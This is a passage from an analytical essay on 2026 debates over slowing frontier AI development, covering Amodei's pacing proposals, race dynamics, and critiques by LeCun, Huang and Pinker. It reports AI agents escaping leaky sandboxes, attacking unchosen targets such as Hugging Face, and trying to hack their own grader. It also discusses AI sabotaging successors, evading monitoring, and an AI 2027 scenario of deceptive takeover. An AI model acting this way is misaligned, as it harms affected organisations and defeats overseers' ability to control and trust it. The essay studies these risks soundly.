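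That is a serious problem for any permanent ban, but it depends on a system that he says is in many ways less mature than the big companies' models. If AGI comes from large computing centers first, inspectors will have something to monitor. It is also odd to cite the difficulty of enforcing a pause while building the technology that would make it unenforceable.

Goertzel thinks an open network that nobody owns would be safer than a secretive company, because many people could inspect it and no single group could use it for its own purposes. Shapira introduced him as an optimist on these grounds in the debate *Dr Ben Goertzel vs Liron Shapira*. But Goertzel acknowledges that a terrorist group with an AGI only a tenth as intelligent as the shared network might still design a devastating bioweapon. He also says that rich participants could take over the network's governance, and that he has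 no proven solution to this.

He still considers catastrophe unlikely but writes that if the odds are meaningfully above zero, people obviously need to think hard about it. This is close to the fallback position he found irritating in 2012. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what to do.

### How his predictions have turned out

Goertzel has been right about how researchers would learn. By experimenting on working models, they have learned things they probably could not have learned from theory alone. He expected developers to convey human values through interaction instead of formal definitions, and training on human feedback is a crude version of that. Nobody has produced a safety proof for any of the leading language models.

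Progress has also been fairly gradual, as Goertzel predicted, with no sudden leap to superintelligence. But this is weak evidence against the Singularity Institute, which expected the leap only after AI reached a certain level. Goertzel now says nobody knows how fast a takeoff would be.

He was wrong about who would build the leading systems, and how. In 2012 OpenCog was perhaps half finished, and he planned to educate it somewhat like a child. The most capable systems came instead from large companies that trained language models on enormous amounts of text. This weakens his best answer to the argument about random minds, because he had promised a careful upbringing and the companies are racing one another. But a model that has learned from human writing is hardly a random mind, so the change in technology doesn't only help his opponents' case.

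Events also happened in a different order than in his program, where the theory and the collective decision came before superhuman AI and the early systems were for study. Companies instead sold the early systems to the public and began using them to build the next ones before anyone had a solid theory of their ethics. Humanity has made no collective decision about whether to continue.

His ranking of the dangers is harder to judge. Malicious use is a real problem and was the most common worry in the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues. But the OpenAI agents attacked targets that nobody had chosen, without a malicious user or a hard takeoff. The choice between bad people and runaway superintelligence left out this danger, which arrived earlier than either side's emphasis suggested.

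In 2010 Goertzel was glad that so few people believed the Scary Idea, because he thought it would be harmful if it spread. The claim that did spread was mostly a weaker one. Many of the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, far below the near-certainty of the Scary Idea. Goertzel himself had said in 2012 that it was almost obvious that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value.

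## Would slowing capability work help safety research?

Anyone who wants to slow AI development has to explain what people would do with the extra time. Amodei writes that this was always the question about a pause and had no good answer in 2023. He compares studying the alignment of that year's models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. By September 2026 he thought there was an answer, but some longtime supporters of a slowdown replied that his version was far too small.

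### What changed Amodei's mind

Two developments convinced him. Recursive self-improvement had begun, and he feared that capabilities would advance faster than people's ability to understand and control them. AI agents had also caused security incidents, the most serious at OpenAI and milder ones at other companies, including his own. These incidents did minimal economic damage, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned, could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

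Both developments are reasons to fear the next few years, but Amodei makes a separate argument for what a slowdown would achieve. He says current models are worth studying because researchers can watch alignment fail in practice and test remedies. He believes that if companies spent an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The delay would also give the public longer to decide how to use the technology.

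Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had expressed a similar view by early September. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as believing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

Amodei is probably too dismissive of a pause in 2023. Governments could have used the six months to write laws, and universities could have used them to train researchers. Neither task required a model capable of deception. Safety researchers would have gained little from six more months with weak models if they can learn only from strong ones. Even so, a six-month pause would probably be much more useful in 2026 than in 2023.

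### Three steps and five principles

In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, ongoing access much like an employee's. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
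2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult, so it needs government support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that everyone complies.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. This is a fair objection, because evaluators can find out whether a company has broken a promise, but somebody else has to penalize the company for breaking it.

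In November, Amodei turned to legislation and named five principles for it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes most of the details:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) or start using it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organizations they license, test the models as well.
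- **Embedded evaluators.** The access that Anthropic granted voluntarily becomes compulsory for all frontier companies.
- **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** After a company trains a significantly more capable model, it has to wait before using that model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen the period.
- **Pacing the frontier.** Amodei favors blocking models that reach certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match.

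The government could also block the sale and internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk, which partly answers Karpf. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

The speed limit is aimed at what Amodei calls "full" recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without any human intervention or understanding. He considers some uses of AI in AI research unremarkable, such as filtering data and making calculations on chips more efficient, which companies have used models to do for years.

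### How much time would the plan gain?

A waiting period would probably slow capability work by a few months, according to the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. Lifland reports the group's estimates for a waiting period that starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement in a model. He calls this assumption generous.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
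|---|---|---|
| 14 days, Anthropic's voluntary experiment | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, proposed for the law | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, so they are only a rough guide. Amodei wants an extra year or two, but by these estimates the waiting period he proposes for the law would provide less than half a year. Unless agencies lengthen it a lot, the rest has to come from his fifth principle, which depends on officials deciding whether a model's safeguards are good enough. Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to keep people from contesting such decisions.

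Häggström calculated that the 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that Anthropic would go through six more generations of models after recursive self-improvement takes off.

The AI Futures Project wants a much larger slowdown. It thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. Lifland and his colleagues would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, they would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing, and try to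 slow China down as well.

Amodei and Lifland differ mainly over how hard alignment is. If two more years of research would be enough, Amodei's plan could work with modest help from other countries. If it takes ten, no country can provide the time alone. A track record could settle this, though better forecasts of AI progress can't. For example, safety researchers could publish predictions of which alignment problems they will solve by a certain date. A short slowdown would look more adequate if they met most of their deadlines, and much less adequate if they kept missing them.

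### A limit measured by text prediction

On 30 November 2026, the day Amodei published his second essay, Altman and Brockman proposed two principles. OpenAI's text calls for "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and would let companies pass each capability threshold only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. Such limits require some way to measure capabilities. The commentator Stephen Downes thought this was a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He could be right, because a company that always sets the next limit just above its next model never has to wait. The proposal is useful only if the limits sometimes stop a company from building a model it wants to build.

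The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. A model that typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10, which is worse than the perplexity of 5 it would have if it typically gave 1 in 5. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. Pachocki argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that modern AI methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict a huge amount of text, so companies should compare how well their models predict it.

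OpenAI published results for 13 of its models, tested on its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second. This is a useful warning, and without it outsiders might have taken much longer to notice the change. However, OpenAI has acknowledged that the sample of text was small.

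Perplexity is a much worse basis for a limit because it measures only the result of pretraining, the first of two main stages in training a language model. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, it practices tasks such as solving science problems or writing programs, and gets rewards for doing well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that perplexity changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from reinforcement learning, so a limit on perplexity would have missed it.

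Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal but criticized the yardstick. In Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he offers to collaborate on shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own loss figures, but he sees three drawbacks. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarizes them:

- **Progress it can't detect.** OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.
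- **Cheating.** A company could change its training method so that the loss looked worse while the model remained just as capable.
- **A push toward riskier training.** With pretraining capped, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce behavior that people don't intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some of the recent incidents.

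The last of these is the most serious, because the limit could make companies rely more on the kind of training that safety researchers most need to improve. Kaplan would also track the abilities of fully trained models, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A limit that combined these measures would be harder to cheat but also harder to agree on. Companies could find out whether to include perplexity by testing their models on the same text and checking how well the results predict dangerous abilities in the fully trained models. The raw numbers aren't directly comparable between companies, because their models divide text into pieces differently.

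### Do safety researchers need more capable systems to study?

The oldest argument against slowing is that safety research depends on capability research, because people learn most from advanced systems. Goertzel's program of building first and deciding later relied on this argument. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing but presents the argument fairly. Researchers who study a weaker system often can't tell whether their results will hold for a stronger one. If alignment progress depends mostly on stronger systems becoming available, slowing capability research slows alignment research too.

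But a slowdown only delays new models, and researchers can keep studying the existing ones, so the argument works only if they are running out of things to learn from those. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers could learn 100 useful things from each generation of models, that they discover half of what remains every year, and that they move on whenever a new generation arrives. Suppose also that the fifth generation will be dangerous, so they have to learn what they can from the first four.

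| Time between generations | Findings per year | Findings before the dangerous generation |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | about 59 | about 117 |
| 1 year | 50 | 200 |
| 2 years | about 38 | 300 |

When new models arrive more slowly, researchers learn more than twice as much in total before the danger arrives, although critics are right that they learn less per year. The total matters more for safety than the yearly rate.

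But findings from early generations may not apply to later ones. Suppose only the fourth generation is similar enough to the dangerous one to be informative. Researchers then get about 29 useful findings at the fast pace and 75 at the slow one, so slowing still helps, but only during the fourth generation. This is close to Amodei's reason for opposing a pause in 2023 and supporting pacing now, and it's a good argument if he is right about which models are informative.

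Companies could test whether safety methods carry over to new models by applying the methods developed on each model, unchanged, to its successor and publishing how many still work. If most do, time spent on today's models is valuable. If most fail, the slowdown has to come later, and researchers need a way to recognize the last safe generation when it arrives.

### Would delay only store up progress?

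A pause might also be followed by a burst of progress. While companies are forbidden to train larger models, chip makers keep making chips and researchers keep finding better training methods. When the pause ends, companies can use all the new chips and methods at once, and the next model is a much bigger leap than it would otherwise have been. Safety researchers lose the chance to study the intermediate models and get little or no extra time.

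How serious this is depends on what stops. Suppose the computing power used in the largest training runs grows 4.5-fold a year, and better methods make each unit of it three times as effective each year, so "effective" computing power grows 13.5-fold a year. Suppose also that AI becomes dangerous at a level of effective computing power more than a year away. The table shows what a one-year pause would do.

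| What stops for a year | Delay to the dangerous level | Leap in effective computing power afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs only | none | 13.5-fold |
| Training runs and research on methods | about 5 months | 4.5-fold |
| Training runs and growth in computing power | about 7 months | 3-fold |
| All of these | 1 year | none |

The objection is very strong against a pause that stops only training runs, but it doesn't apply to one that stops everything. Real cases are less extreme than the first row because training methods are hard to improve without trying them at scale.

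The AI Futures Project's modeling supports the same conclusion. Anthropic has said it will delay a pretraining run by six weeks while its other research continues. Lifland reports that this pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The company would therefore make up for more than 90% of the delay. Kaplan raises the same problem in criticizing a limit on pretraining. According to Lorica's summary in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), companies that have reached the limit could spend the wait finding better ways to train models.

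A lasting limit allows less catch-up growth than a short pause. Under the same assumptions, if the dangerous level is five years away and governments permanently freeze the size of the largest training runs, better methods alone would take nearly 12 years to reach it. But if AI systems speed up research so much that methods improve tenfold a year, the dangerous level is about 3.4 years away without the freeze and 5.7 years away with it. The freeze then adds a little over two years instead of almost seven. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz says that efficiency gains appear to be a very large part of the recent acceleration, which suggests that limiting only the size of training runs is becoming less useful.

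The AI Futures Project therefore favors limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research, which would also slow the search for better methods. Governments could also reduce the jump in capabilities when a slowdown ends by letting companies scale up in stages.

Anthropic's six-week delay will provide a small test of whether such delays slow capability progress. If its next model arrives six weeks late and is no better than expected, the delay slowed progress. If the company makes up the time, or the model is correspondingly more capable, the delay mostly just postponed the release of that progress. One model from one company won't settle the question, but companies could publish enough about their methods and computing power for outsiders to repeat the comparison.

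### Would a less careful rival take the lead?

Many people who accept everything so far still oppose slowing because they don't trust whoever is in second place. The argument differs for companies and countries.

Amodei built Anthropic on the company version, although he has always denied that the aim is to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. His "Race to the Top" relies on setting an example. When recruits choose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he tells them to explain this to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works better for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. Anthropic has also said that a pause by one laboratory would change which laboratory leads without creating the wider deliberation that is missing.

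Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's example encourages rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as to improve their safety practices. He considers even Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate, so he thinks the improvements don't make up for the race. He also notes that Amodei accepts a company can influence others from second place.

The events of September 2026 give Mowshowitz some support. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) recounts that within hours of Amodei's commitment, Altman promised to accept embedded evaluators. Anthropic influenced its main competitor by publishing a promise. It could have done that without having the best model, although people might have paid less attention. Researchers could settle the matter by listing the safety practices that spread between companies and checking whether the company that started each one was ahead at the time.

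The country version is about China, and Trump rejected pacing because he said it would give China a competitive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the reasoning behind this view, which assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else, that it matters enormously who that is, and that other countries are racing or probably will. On these assumptions, the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. Their example payoffs, of which only the order matters, are 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both do, and 0 for holding back while the other side races.

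Their reply is that racing has dangers even for the winner, because a country in a hurry gives up some safety. They list five dangers:

- a misaligned AGI takes power
- the winner misuses an aligned one
- a rival starts a war to prevent defeat
- repeated disruptions cause societies to collapse
- people gradually hand over control to AI systems that each behave as intended

These dangers rest on different assumptions, so someone who dismisses one still has to consider the others. If racing adds a 6% chance of each, and the dangers are independent, it adds about a 27% chance of at least one.

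The example below adds danger to their payoffs by assuming, for simplicity, that racing brings a 40% chance of catastrophe and that a catastrophe is worth 0, the same as losing the race.

| What a country does | Payoff if the rival holds back | Payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Races, with no added danger | 4 | 2 |
| Races, with a 40% chance of catastrophe | 2.4 | 1.2 |

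Whether racing is the best choice now depends on what the rival does. If the rival holds back, the country should hold back too, given these payoffs, whenever racing adds more than a 25% chance of catastrophe. If the rival is certain to race, racing is still better than losing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified in that case, but they think such certainty is implausible and that a country's own behavior affects what its rival does. In the example, holding back is better if the chance that the rival races is below one in three. A country that fears a race therefore has a strong reason to lower that chance through agreements, inspections or deterrence.

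They also doubted in 2025 that a race to AGI had begun. That doubt was easier to hold before an American president publicly rejected slowing down, which gives China good reason to expect the United States to race. But Amodei mentions that the two governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline doesn't limit anything, but governments unwilling to cooperate at all would be unlikely to set one up.

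A country can also slow down a little without any agreement. If the United States led by nine months, a waiting period that set it back two to five months would still leave it ahead. Amodei also wants to keep restrictions on exports to China, which would help preserve the lead. This argument is a good answer to people who oppose any slowdown, but it can't justify the many years that Lifland wants.

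The China argument depends on whether inspectors can reliably detect large training runs and whether China would slow down if the United States did. If both are true, the case for racing mostly fails. A trial agreement on something narrow, such as a shared waiting period, could provide some of the evidence needed to settle the argument. The risk would be small because either side could leave if the other cheated.

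### Will AI do the safety research?

Some people think slowing down is unnecessary because AI will soon do the safety research itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI once planned to build an automated alignment researcher as capable as a human one, then use it to align more powerful systems. Google DeepMind also expects AI to help people oversee other AI systems. If thousands of automated researchers become available, they may do in a few days what takes human researchers a year today, so delaying them looks like a mistake.

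Whether this works depends on how much AI speeds up each kind of research. In the earlier example, safety researchers complete only 4,000 of the 6,000 researcher-years of work they need before the dangerous threshold, and speeding up both kinds of research equally doesn't change that. If AI makes capability researchers five times as productive and safety researchers three times, the safety researchers complete only 2,400. They finish in time only if AI speeds up safety research at least 1.5 times as much as capability research.

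So far, the evidence suggests that capability research is benefiting first. The loss of OpenAI's models has been falling about seven times as fast as before, and Amodei attributes the recent acceleration mainly to AI's role in building the next generation. Nobody has published evidence of a comparable acceleration in alignment. This may be partly because alignment is harder to measure, with no equivalent of perplexity. But Pachocki says that no laboratory has solved alignment well enough to continue at full speed, which suggests that automated safety research isn't keeping up.

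If researchers don't yet know how to align a model, they also can't simply trust its advice about alignment. It might make convincing mistakes or deliberately leave a flaw in its successor. People would have to check the work at human speed. Lifland calls the companies' plans for automated safety research "nebulous" and doesn't expect them to solve the problem within a year or two.

Even if AI does most of the safety research, slowing capability work can still help. Under the waiting period Amodei describes, companies could use a new model for safety research immediately but would have to wait before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. Suppose a new model arrives every 150 days and makes researchers 1.5 times as productive as the previous one did. With a 75-day waiting period, safety researchers have the better model all the time and capability researchers have it half the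 time. Safety research then gains 20% relative to capability research, which raises the 4,000 researcher-years in the example to 4,800. That isn't enough, but the extra time comes when AI can contribute most. The rule would be hard to enforce for projects that improve both safety and capabilities.

Companies could measure how much AI helps by giving similar teams the same tasks with and without their newest model, and comparing the speed-up for safety tasks with the speed-up for capability tasks. They could also test whether AI systems can be trusted to do safety research by giving them models with planted flaws and counting how many they find and report. If AI sped up safety research more than capability research and reliably reported the flaws, a slowdown before such systems arrived would be much harder to justify. If it failed either test, companies would be relying on help that might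 arrive too late or be unsafe to use.

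## Are the warnings driven by fear or self-interest?

People who dismiss the warnings often claim both that the danger isn't real and that those who warn of it are frightened or have something to sell. These claims need different evidence, because the first is about machines and the second is about people. Motives matter mainly because most people can't check the danger themselves and have to decide whose word to take.

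LeCun, Huang and the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker are among the most prominent critics of the 2026 warnings, and each has an argument about the danger itself. All three think AI needs some safety measures, but they deny that it is likely to end the world.

### LeCun on leaky sandboxes and gradual progress

Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, summarizes an interview that LeCun gave to *Fortune* at the start of October. He said he had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents with AI agents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 12 October he spoke about the future at an event in Seoul, which 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, covered for a Korean news site. Together, his remarks make this argument:

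1. The agents did what people had asked them to do. They caused trouble because their sandboxes (closed-off computing environments for testing) were "leaky and horribly designed".
2. Competent security would have prevented the incidents.
3. Current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity. Outside mathematics and software, it only reproduces knowledge that people already have.
4. AI will improve gradually in many fields, so an overwhelmingly powerful system can't suddenly appear.
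5. An AI takeover is therefore science fiction, and with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets.

In Amodei's account, the OpenAI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, which seems to contradict the first premise. LeCun could answer that the agents were only pursuing their task. But alignment researchers worry about systems that pursue their tasks by means nobody wanted, so a bad sandbox and a badly aligned agent can both be to blame.

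Suppose agents try to break out in one test run out of ten, and the sandbox fails to stop one attempt in a hundred. Then one run in a thousand ends in an escape, and lowering either rate makes escapes rarer. However, a more capable agent will find leaks that a weaker one missed. If engineers make the sandbox ten times better while the agents become ten times better at escaping, the escape rate stays the same. Keeping sandboxes ahead of the agents inside them is safety research by almost any definition. LeCun also said that many AI laboratories lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity, which seems to be a reason to do more of this research.

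The exception in his third premise is large, because mathematics and software are the skills an AI system most needs to help build its successor. AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis by the end of November. Muehlhauser's example of a dangerous AI in 2012 was a machine whose goal was to solve that problem. AI produced the actual proof without causing a catastrophe, which counts a little in LeCun's favor.

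LeCun also thinks that AI trained on existing information doesn't understand the physical world well enough, and that robots will need a new kind of system that predicts what happens next. If he is right, a takeover is further away than Amodei fears. But this argument is about how much time people have, and LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is trying to build such systems, which would leave people less time if it succeeds.

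Gradual progress does give people a chance to notice problems, but that helps only if they react in time. Gradual progress can also be fast, as the recent acceleration in OpenAI's models shows. The comparison with jets is also an argument for regulation, because a new airliner can't carry passengers until its manufacturer has satisfied a regulator that the design is safe. If the comparison holds, the most capable AI systems should face a similar requirement.

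### Huang's zero

Huang put the risk more bluntly. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reports that he told CBS there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending in 2030 and called the warnings irresponsible. He added more in a podcast interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, which Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, describes. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody has a scientific basis for estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe.
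2. The people who predict one have a "horrible" track record.
3. Safety is mainly an engineering problem, and existing laws can hold companies accountable.
4. Frightening the public does harm.
5. So companies should stop making such predictions, put engineers to work on safety, and go as fast as they can without compromising it.

Klein had asked Huang about Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI causes societal collapse. Huang said it was "not grounded on science". Hinton would partly agree, since he told CNN in August that such figures were a "wild guess". But if nobody has the evidence to say 10%, the same is true of zero. Someone who has no idea which of the two to believe could average Huang's 0% with 15%, the middle of Hinton's range, and get 7.5%.

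With about eight billion people alive, even a 0.1% chance of extinction amounts to eight million expected deaths, so if Huang only meant that the risk is too small to worry about, it matters how small it is. His 2030 deadline also makes his claim easier to defend, since a world that is certain to survive 2030 could still be in danger in 2035. And Amodei's most specific warning was about hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, not the end of the world.

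Every prediction of human extinction that people can check has failed, but this would be true however dangerous the world was, because nobody would survive to check a correct one. It makes more sense to compare what the two sides predicted about earlier developments, such as how capable AI would become and how it would behave.

Most supporters of safety research would agree that safety is an engineering problem, but they doubt that engineers will solve it in time. Existing law mostly makes companies pay for harm after they cause it, which works poorly when the damage could exceed everything a company owns.

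Huang said warnings about AI might scare young people away from college. Pinker made a similar argument, citing a 2013 survey of four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who expected our way of life to end within a century agreed that people should focus on looking after themselves and those they love. A reply to him, *A detailed critique of one section of Steven Pinker’s*, objects that writers on these risks also give people reasons for hope. Any such harm is a reason to be careful about how one warns people, but it has no bearing on whether the warning is true.

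Huang had sounded different shortly before. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, reports that weeks earlier he had declined to call fears of AI a hoax and had said that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. (The gap may have been only days, because Dina connects the first of these remarks with a conference that took place around 14 September.)

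The two positions are compatible if Huang is sure that no company is losing control. But Pachocki, who knows OpenAI's models far better than Huang does, didn't think any laboratory had solved alignment well enough to continue at full speed for long. By Huang's rule, Pachocki's view is close to a reason to slow down.

### Pinker's doubts about superintelligence

Pinker has the most developed case of the three, and he set out much of it in an argument with Scott Alexander. Alexander is a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote AI 2027, a forecast in which AI exterminates humanity in one of two endings. In September 2026 he challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), because he considered such debates a spectator sport, and offered written arguments instead. Alexander answered on 6 October, and Pinker wrote a much longer reply in November.

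His position, including arguments he has made since 2019, comes to this:

1. Intelligence isn't a single quantity that can grow without limit. Any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can only learn about the world by observation and experiment.
2. Intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power with it.
3. Nobody would build a powerful machine with a single goal and no safeguards.
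4. AI depends on chips and electricity that people provide.
5. Extinction scenarios need several of these points to be wrong, so they are unlikely, and the odds that people attach to them mean very little.

**Is intelligence one quantity or many?** In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replies that he needs only a common-sense notion of intelligence. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will surpass people. He accepts that progress will level off eventually but sees no reason for that to happen just below the human level. He also cites studies of rats, primates and birds in which animals that did well on one mental task tended to do well on others, and he says the same is true of successive AI models.

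Measurements by Ren and colleagues support him on this, because a single score accounted for most of the differences in ability between chat models. The remaining differences could reflect the unevenness Pinker describes, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that general ability is meaningless for AI.

Alexander also criticizes Pinker's record. In 2022, both men took part in email exchanges about whether bigger language models would keep getting better. *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* describes Pinker as more impressed by GPT-3's blunders and Alexander as more impressed by its abilities. One blunder was failing to say how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to the two already there, which GPT-4 could do easily. In 2023 Pinker doubted that the technology would improve exponentially, and Alexander points out that an OpenAI model has since solved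 the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids.

Pinker underestimated how fast AI would improve. This makes him less credible on what it will be able to do next, but he could still be right about whether it will kill people.

The second half of his first premise holds up better. Even a brilliant system can't work out a new drug's side effects just by thinking, so the need for experiments will limit how fast it can change the world. The writer Richard Hanania came to a related view, that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, and discussed it with Pinker in emails included in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*. But a system doesn't need to know everything to be dangerous. Thousands of copies of a program that hacks as well as the best humans could do enormous damage, and such a program can run experiments on software very quickly.

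Pinker thinks people are projecting a "will to power" onto software. According to a forum comment on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell answered him in a podcast debate with convergent instrumental goals, which Muehlhauser had used against Goertzel. A system could seek power without enjoying it, because resources help with almost any task. Pinker's argument is a good reply to anyone who imagines an ambitious, resentful machine, but not to Russell. Goertzel's doubt about whether the systems people actually build will behave this way still applies.

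A standard example in this debate is a machine that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (Why Evolution Is True, 2019) quotes Pinker's reply that nobody would build a machine with only that goal. He says that even his food processor has a safety guard, and he accuses Russell of imagining technology without safeguards and then announcing that it needs them.

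But somebody has to invent the safeguards, so if Pinker is confident because people will build them, he has a good reason to support the research that produces them. The engineers who designed the food processor knew exactly how it could hurt someone, and it doesn't look for ways around its guard. By contrast, OpenAI's agents tried to hack their own grader, which OpenAI didn't intend. The worry is that developers will fail to give a system the goals they meant to, which can happen without anyone choosing a stupid goal.

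**Could people pull the plug?** *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical scorecard in the novelist's voice, includes the argument that AI depends on people for chips and electricity, along with Alexander's reply that people will hand over the power to the machine. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) opens with a passage from AI 2027 that describes how this might happen. The AI waits until people believe they have solved alignment, covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, and only then kills everyone. AI's dependence on people therefore protects them only while it lasts, so someone who relies on this protection should be wary of letting AI run power stations and chip factories.

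Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. He calls such numbers "moods with decimal points", a phrase Robbins quotes. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) opens with Pinker's complaint from that year that people who fear AI build long chains of reasoning out of dubious assumptions.

A prediction that depends on many steps is less likely to come true than it feels. If a disaster requires five steps and each has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the disaster has about a 3% chance. Each step would need a probability of roughly 72 to 80% to produce Alexander's odds. But there may be more than one route to disaster, and three independent routes at 3% each give a total chance of about 9%. Pinker's argument can therefore lower a high estimate a lot, but not to near zero unless some step is close to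 impossible, and the dispute over the first four premises doesn't identify such a step.

Pinker also emphasizes the year 2027, which was the forecast's most likely year when it was published. In the scenario he quotes, AI kills people in mid-2030, so by the end of 2027 we can check the predictions about how fast AI develops, but not the prediction that it will kill people.

Pinker and Alexander disagree less in practice than their tone suggests. Robbins observes that both consider AI dangerous and want regulation but not a ban. Pinker would add safeguards such as making companies liable for harm, while Alexander also wants limits on computing power.

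### What a speaker's motives can show

Some of the argument about AI is about why people hold their views. Constantin reports that LeCun blames effective altruism (a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and has put a lot of money into AI safety) for a "paranoia" inside AI companies. Alexander accused Pinker of spreading claims that people fear AI because they are men or live unconventionally. Pinker denied attacking him and wrote that criticizing an idea differs from attacking a person, which is a useful distinction for both sides. Fear can distort someone's judgment, but it can also be a reasonable response to evidence, and one has to look at the evidence to tell which.

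The motives of people who give warnings matter because they affect what those people would say if the danger weren't real. The table uses invented numbers for a listener who initially sees a 10% chance of serious danger.

| Speaker | Chance of saying this if the danger is real | Chance of saying it if it isn't | Listener's estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial expert warns | 90% | 10% | 50% |
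| Expert who profits from warning warns | 90% | 80% | about 11% |
| Impartial expert denies the danger | 10% | 90% | about 1% |
| Expert who profits from denial denies it | 80% | 90% | about 9% |

An expert's view should change a listener's mind a great deal if the expert is impartial, but barely if the expert is biased. Discovering that a speaker is biased should return the listener to roughly their original estimate of the danger, never below it. So even if every company head had warned purely for money, that would be a reason to ignore the warnings and look at other evidence, such as how AI agents behave.

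### Three charges against companies that warn

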